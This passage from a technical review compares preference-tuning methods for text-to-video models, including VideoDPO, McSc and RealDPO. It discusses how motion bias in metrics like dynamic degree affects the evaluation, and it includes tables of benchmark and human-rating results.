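| VideoCrafter2 | VideoDPO | 32.64 | 81.93 |
| VideoCrafter2 | McSc | 43.26 | 83.97 |
| T2V-Turbo | None | 27.78 | 80.95 |
| T2V-Turbo | VideoDPO | 29.86 | 81.80 |
| CogVideo | None | 31.25 | 79.30 |
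| CogVideo | VideoDPO | 38.89 | 79.80 |

VideoDPO raised the overall score of all three models. After tuning, VideoCrafter2's videos had less motion, which Wu and colleagues cite as an earlier sign of motion bias, but the other two models' videos had more. Each model learned from its own clips, so the effect may depend on how often its moving clips contain faults. If a model's moving clips look about as clean as its still ones, they will get higher scores when the score includes motion.

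McSc uses a reward model that writes out its reasoning about each aspect of a video before it gives an overall judgment. Yang and colleagues found that its scores for motion and visual quality were strongly negatively correlated. They therefore changed the weights in the DPO loss. Let d be the preferred clip's motion score minus the rejected clip's, adding the scores for moving objects and a moving camera. The two clips get the weights

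preferred: 0.5 + σ(d), rejected: 1.5 − σ(d).

If both clips move equally, d is 0, both weights are 1, and the loss is ordinary DPO. If the preferred clip moves less and d is −2, its weight falls to 0.62, so the model imitates it less. But the weight on the rejected clip rises to 1.38, which pushes the model harder away from the clip with more motion and seems to work against the method's purpose.

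McSc nevertheless kept VideoCrafter2's motion at the base model's level and gave it the highest overall score. The weights probably helped, because correcting for both kinds of motion preserved more movement than correcting for either alone. However, the reported motion scores don't include McSc's reward model with ordinary DPO, so some of the improvement over VideoDPO may come from better preference labels.

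### Whether more motion is more ability

Dynamic degree doesn't take the prompt into account, so a clip of a sleeping cat can score low even though it should hardly move. A shaking camera can also raise the score when nothing is happening in the scene. In their work on SkyReels, Choi and colleagues subtracted the typical motion of the whole frame to reduce the effect of camera movement. They also set the reward to zero when the fastest parts of the picture moved too quickly.

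More movement can also mean more mistakes. In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned CogVideoX-5B on videos of people doing everyday activities. In their version of DPO, the preferred clip is always a real video and the rejected clips come from the model. They compared this with fine-tuning on the real videos alone and with two methods that use reward models, LiFT and VideoAlign. People ranked the results, and the researchers converted the rankings into scores out of 100.

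| Version | Dynamic degree | Motion quality, rated by people | Overall quality, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 55.56 | 65.56 | 65.56 |
| Fine-tuned on real videos | 66.67 | 59.11 | 58.22 |
| LiFT | 38.89 | 65.00 | 67.34 |
| VideoAlign | 50.00 | 57.22 | 61.00 |
| RealDPO | 55.56 | 71.00 | 73.33 |

The version that produced the most motion had the lowest overall quality rating. Its clips included collapsing limbs and a dog whose four legs didn't work together. RealDPO improved the motion ratings without changing the amount of motion. The dynamic degree scores are all multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests a small test set, so the exact differences may not mean much.

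People also rated LiFT's clips slightly higher overall than the base model's, though far fewer of LiFT's clips moved. Motion bias may have affected this evaluation too, or the base model's extra movement may have been bad enough that viewers were better off without it. An overall rating can't distinguish between these explanations, but asking people separately whether the requested action happened and whether it looked natural would come closer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, LiFT's clip looked better than the fine-tuned model's, but the man never shook the dog's paw as the prompt required.

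VBench roughly automates the first question by checking whether a clip shows the human action named in the prompt. Wan's pretrained model scored 79 without guidance and 96 with it, and the version tuned with the motion reward scored 95. The tuned model produced more clips with movement than the guided one but no more recognizable actions, though both scores were already close to the maximum.
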